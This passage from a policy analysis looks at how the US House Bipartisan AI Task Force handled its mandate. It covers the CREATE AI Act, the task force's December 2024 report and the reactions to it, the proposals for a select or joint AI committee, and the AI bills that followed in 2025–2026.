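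There is less evidence of how individual chairs treated the task force. Resistance became more visible in February 2025, when Obernolte was pressing for a select committee on AI. He said in Axios' *What we're hearing* (2025) that existing committees were pushing back because they felt "we want to steal their jurisdiction away". He denied wanting this and said he did not mind if the House referred a bill to two or three committees, as long as there was "a nucleus to get it launched".

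### The CREATE AI Act

The CREATE AI Act, the bill at the top of Obernolte's list, shows how much the task force's support could help a proposal. Anna Eshoo introduced it in July 2023, seven months before she joined the task force. It would have made permanent the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared service that gives researchers computing power, data and software. The NSF had launched a pilot in January 2024. Several task force members brought the bill up with TIME the next month, and it eventually had 66 co-sponsors from both parties. OpenAI, Google and IBM endorsed it, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 5077, the Create AI Act* (2023).

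The bill still had to go through Lucas's committee, which approved it with the other eight in September 2024. At that meeting, members accepted an amendment from Lofgren that authorised $430 million a year for six years, or nearly $2.6 billion in total. Congress would have had to provide the money in a separate spending bill. Neither the original House bill nor the version a Senate committee approved in July had included any funding.

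Computing power for AI research is expensive, so Lofgren's amendment would have made the programme much more useful if Congress had funded it. The amendment also put the bill at odds with what House Republicans had reportedly told Scalise in June about research spending. DLA Piper expected trouble because Congress was running out of time before the election. Later that month, after the Science Committee approved another AI bill he had co-sponsored, Obernolte promised in Axios' *House Science advances two AI bills* (2024) to "fight" for floor time.

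The CREATE AI Act never got a vote on the House floor in that Congress, and the task force had no power to schedule one. It is hard to know whether the bill's cost or the legislative calendar mattered more. When the task force's report came out in December, Beyer said in a statement carried by the Augusta Free Press that it recommended putting NAIRR into law. The bill was due to expire with that Congress a couple of weeks later.

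Obernolte and Beyer reintroduced the CREATE AI Act in March 2025. The Computing Research Association warned in *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) that the bill faced new challenges in Trump's Washington. The Science Committee, under its new chair, Brian Babin of Texas, did not vote on the bill until 25 June 2026, when it approved it 29 to 0. Obernolte argued that without a shared resource, advanced research might take place only "behind closed doors by large companies", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He was also including NAIRR in a broader draft law with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

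The bill had now cleared the same committee twice without a recorded opponent. LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) lists the June vote as the bill's latest action. McDaniel (2026) reported in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* that the House went home early in September 2026 and put off its return until after the midterm elections.

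## Whether the mandate was met, and the case for a stronger body

The task force gave its report to Johnson and Jeffries on 17 December 2024, just over two weeks before the 118th Congress ended. On a literal reading of the mandate, the members did most of what the two leaders had asked. They delivered many principles and recommendations, but fewer proposals ready to introduce as bills. They also put off deciding whether federal law should override state AI laws.

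### How the members worked

Obernolte told a Ripon Society audience that the group met 25 times in 2024. The society is a policy organisation with Republican roots. After the first meeting, he had told Fox News that he wanted a hearing or two on each part of the planned framework. The task force wrote in its report that it had heard from more than a hundred experts.

The House task force heard from at least some of the technology industry's critics, whereas the Senate's forums had drawn complaints about how many seats went to technology companies. *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) quotes Maya Wiley, who led the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. She said that she and Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law had both spoken to the group, and she thanked Jeffries and Lieu for making sure that civil rights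 got proper attention. Bera also asked health care organisations for information, according to Kudrin and colleagues.

House committee staff helped with the work. Lieu praised the "tremendous staff work" behind the report in the statement from Hakeem Jeffries's office. Using committee staff probably made it easier to consult the committees, because those aides knew what their chairs would accept.

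Obernolte had far more technical training than most of his colleagues and could have dominated the group. Issa told Bloomberg Government that Obernolte did not "push his conclusions" and encouraged the others to learn for themselves. Bera recalled that "the more questions we asked, the more questions we had".

### The report against the charge

| What Johnson and Jeffries asked for | What the task force delivered | Met? |
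|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles | Seven | Yes |
| Forward-looking recommendations | 85 or 89, in 15 chapters | Yes |
| Bipartisan policy proposals | A few specific measures among many general ones | Partly |
| Consultation with the committees of jurisdiction | Help from committee staff; no public record of what each chair said | Probably |
| Consideration of guardrails | A preference for existing regulators over a new agency | Yes, as worded |

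The report gives both 85 and 89 as the total number of recommendations. Kudrin and colleagues use 85, while MacKenzie uses 89 in *House AI Task Force Releases Policy Plan*. The report also contains 66 findings. Its principles include regulating AI sector by sector, moving in small steps and asking whether an AI problem is new.

A fair test of a policy proposal is whether a member of Congress could turn it into a bill without first deciding what it meant. The proposal to put NAIRR into law passes easily, because a bill to do so, the CREATE AI Act, already existed. The two privacy recommendations fail, because asking Congress to promote access to data "in privacy-enhanced ways" and to pursue privacy laws that were "generally applicable and technology-neutral" left open almost everything the parties had been arguing about for years. Most of the recommendations that Kudrin and colleagues describe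 are about as general.

The members were more precise about the government's own use of AI. They wanted agencies to disclose what they used AI systems for and the data and software behind them. Congress could build on a 2020 law that required the White House budget office to issue binding guidance on AI in government.

The members listed several ways Congress could override state AI rules, a power known as preemption. Congress could write one set of rules for the whole country, set a minimum or maximum standard for the states, or forbid them from regulating AI for a fixed period. The members also saw value in letting states experiment. They recommended only a study of existing federal and state rules.

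Readers interpreted that chapter differently. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours rapid adoption of new technology, told Iyer and Hendrix that it highlighted the benefits of a single national framework. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union concluded that Congress should avoid needlessly cutting off the states' authority. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote that the task force "completely punts" on the matter. He feared that a wave of state laws in 2025 could make all its good recommendations irrelevant.

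Thierer was right that the members had avoided the question. They may have had little choice, since Obernolte and Lieu wanted all 24 of them to approve the report.

The members had worried about election deepfakes from the start, but they also left election integrity for later, putting it in an appendix of areas for future exploration. A chapter on content authenticity partly covers the subject by listing political interference among the harms of AI-made video, audio and images. The members proposed no single remedy, whereas Wiley wanted specific measures against AI disinformation aimed at voters. The presidential election was over by December 2024, so advice on it would have come too late for that year.

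The task force put competition policy in the same appendix. Courtney Radsch, who directed the Center for Journalism and Liberty, found this surprising, given how few companies control the chips, data and computing power behind AI. She was harsher about copyright. The members mostly wanted to wait for the courts to decide pending lawsuits, and she thought Congress was giving up its job of writing the law. Waiting was defensible while judges were still working out what existing law allowed, but it left authors and publishers with no answer from the task force on whether AI companies could train on their work.

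Franklin and Beyer had wanted the group to spend some time on whether powerful AI could threaten humanity's existence. If it did, little of that discussion reached the report, and none of the 15 chapters addresses the risk by name. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which is optimistic about technology, praised the members for rejecting "AI doom" scenarios. The task force also did not recommend limits on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but it left room for limits later.

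Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, a group worried about catastrophic risks, still welcomed the members' support for research, standards and evaluations, and their acceptance that some AI risks are truly new. Evaluations could be useful to people on both sides of this argument, since governments need good tests to find out whether a model has dangerous abilities.

### Was it enough?

The report's supporters mostly valued its breadth and bipartisan support. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that if the Senate had produced a roadmap, the House had produced "a full guidebook". Alondra Nelson, who had worked on AI policy in Biden's White House, thought Congress had mostly failed to act on AI but commended the members' good faith. Castro went further and praised the report's clarity about what to regulate and who should do it. The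 report is clear about its general approach, but hardly so about state law or copyright.

Critics objected most to the task force's approach to guardrails, which was to have existing regulators handle AI in their own fields. Obernolte argued that the risk depends on the use, so something unacceptable in a medical device might be harmless in a video game. Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, objected that this approach deals with harm after it has happened. She wanted transparency requirements and safety measures early in a product's development. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the report had "few meaningful policy recommendations" and strongly favoured faster adoption.

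These complaints are partly about the mandate itself. Johnson and Jeffries had asked the members only to consider guardrails, and they did. Obernolte went further and promised to detail the regulatory standards needed, and the critics are right that the report falls short of that promise.

By early 2025 he was describing the report as "a giant to-do list for future Congresses". He also called it probably the most detailed policy document on AI from any legislature in the world. That is hard to accept if laws count as policy documents, because the European Parliament had passed the long and detailed AI Act in March 2024.

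### The request for a select committee

The task force's work ended with the report. In February 2025, House leaders had still not decided what form the group would take in the new Congress, according to Axios. Obernolte wanted a select committee, which FedScoop's *California Republican looks to codify NAIRR, establish select committee on AI* lists among his top priorities. He told the Ripon Society's audience he had been surprised that nearly every policy committee would have to act on AI. Bera said members of both parties had hoped for a select body "in a unanimous way".

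Obernolte's request for a select committee is in some tension with his preference for sectoral regulation, which would seem to favour the committees that already oversee each field. But he wanted the select committee only to get bills started, not to take them over. It would probably be most useful for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, because they don't belong to any single field.

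By late 2026 others were asking for more than a House committee. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, proposed a temporary committee with members from both chambers. The center was worried about automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and thought the threat was urgent enough that Congress should act decisively.

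Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wanted a bipartisan AI committee of both chambers modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Congress created the atomic energy committee in 1946 and gave it the power, unusual for a joint committee, to send bills to the House and Senate. A similar committee for AI could get members of both chambers to agree on a bill early, making each chamber less likely to ignore the other's work.

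But the government controlled almost all nuclear technology in 1946, and few committees had much claim to it. Private companies build AI, and nearly every committee oversees a field where people use it. The Center for American Progress's narrower focus on automated AI research would avoid some of this difficulty.

### The case for the standing committees

Johnson does not seem to have answered Obernolte's request in public. His actions suggest that he preferred to rely on the standing committees. On 20 March 2026, he, Scalise, and the Republican chairmen of Energy and Commerce, Judiciary, and Science issued a joint statement, which the House Judiciary Committee published as *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026). They promised to act on an AI framework that the Trump administration had released that day.

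The Science Committee's record supports Johnson's choice. In June 2026 it approved the CREATE AI Act, one of ten bills on its agenda. Another would have given a basis in law to the government's AI testing centre, the successor to the AI Safety Institute. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin backed amendments to increase the centre's authorised funding and said that it should perhaps get even more. Less than two years earlier, Lucas had warned the same committee about blank checks. The members had become much keener to fund AI testing without the House having to create a new committee.

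Teaching members about AI was one of the task force's main strengths, but standing committees can do this too. In 2026 an Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives and academics. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from the Office of Rep. Min, describes members asking about sexual deepfakes, military systems that might refuse orders on moral grounds, and AI's energy use.

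The CREATE AI Act is probably the best evidence against expecting too much from a select committee. The bill stalled in 2024 for lack of a floor vote, which a select committee could have pressed the majority's leaders to hold but could not have forced. A select committee might help more with a broad bill that several committees would otherwise have to approve separately.

Congress did pass one law on a subject Obernolte considered urgent. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. As of May 2026, it was the only enacted law in the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers only selected subjects. The task force had called for action on deepfakes, but it deserves little credit for the law, because the Senate had passed an earlier version two weeks before the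 report came out.

A new committee may also not be enough because members disagree about what they want from AI policy. In the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), Castro describes two possible alliances across party lines. Populists on the left and right could work together to slow AI down, for example by halting data centre construction or pausing AI development. More business-friendly members of both parties could instead promote adoption, fund safety research and make data centres pay their fair share of electricity costs.

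Castro favours the second alliance and describes the first unflatteringly, but his account points to a weakness in the 2024 model. Equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats do not guarantee a balance between members who want to slow AI down and members who want to speed it up. Whoever chose the members of a select committee could decide much of its outcome in advance.

In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) argues for more expert staff. He wants Congress to rebuild the in-house technology office it lost in 1995, as Foster had also suggested. Such an office could advise every committee without taking bills away from any, so chairs would have less reason to resist it. It would meet the need for technical knowledge that led McCarthy to bring in the MIT professors in 2023, though it would not settle political disagreements.

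### What the House did instead

Several former members of the task force continued working on AI in other groups. House Democrats formed their own commission on AI and the economy for 2026, with Lieu, Foushee and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey as co-chairs. According to Briefly's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy*, Lofgren and Frank Pallone of New Jersey joined them because they were the senior Democrats on Science and on Energy and Commerce. Their membership fixed one weakness of the task force, which had included neither the chair nor the senior Democrat of either committee, but the commission had no Republicans.

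Late in 2026, Beyer was setting up the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Whitesides said "Congress needs to move just as quickly" as AI. Newsweek reported that the caucus would be the first in Congress to focus on the safety and security risks of advanced AI. It will have no more formal power over bills than the older AI caucus.

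Obernolte, the task force's former chair, put more of his effort into legislation. He and Lieu introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, which covers standards, research, government use, workers, crime and education. According to PYMNTS, they presented it as building on the task force's work. With Sara Jacobs, Obernolte also proposed a commission to study AI and the economy, a narrower subject than the one the task force had studied for a year. The commission would send Congress two reports, the first within seven months (MeriTalk, *House companion proposal aims to launch commission to study AI, US jobs*, 2026).

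His most ambitious proposal was the Great American AI Act, which he and Trahan released as a draft in June 2026. Its four "pillars" are frontier models, information on how AI is changing work, cybersecurity, and research. It would also override state regulation for three years, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The task force had listed a temporary ban on state action among its options in 2024, but had not chosen between them. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would authorise $100 million a year for the government's AI testing centre. Obernolte and Lieu's 2024 bill on the centre's predecessor had offered $10 million.

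The draft is much closer than the December 2024 report to the framework Obernolte promised when the task force began. He wrote it with one Democrat and did not need 23 colleagues to approve it. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that House members introduced part of the draft as a separate bipartisan bill in July 2026. The bill would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers. Fazlullah had criticised the task force for leaving out similar transparency requirements.

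Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who was leaving the House, doubted that any of this would produce strong rules. He said technology executives wrote the laws meant to regulate them and funded the politicians who voted on those laws. He predicted that Congress would never "bite the hand that feeds it".

Jeffries is in line to become Speaker in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. In September 2026 he called on lawmakers to "act urgently" on AI (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026). That week 107 House Democrats asked Johnson to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards (Stan, *Action, not vacation*, 2026). Jeffries does not appear to have announced any plan for an AI committee. He will have a good opportunity to create one when the new House adopts its rules in January, but the Democrats about to take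 over the standing committees have waited four years for those chairs and may not want to share their power over AI.
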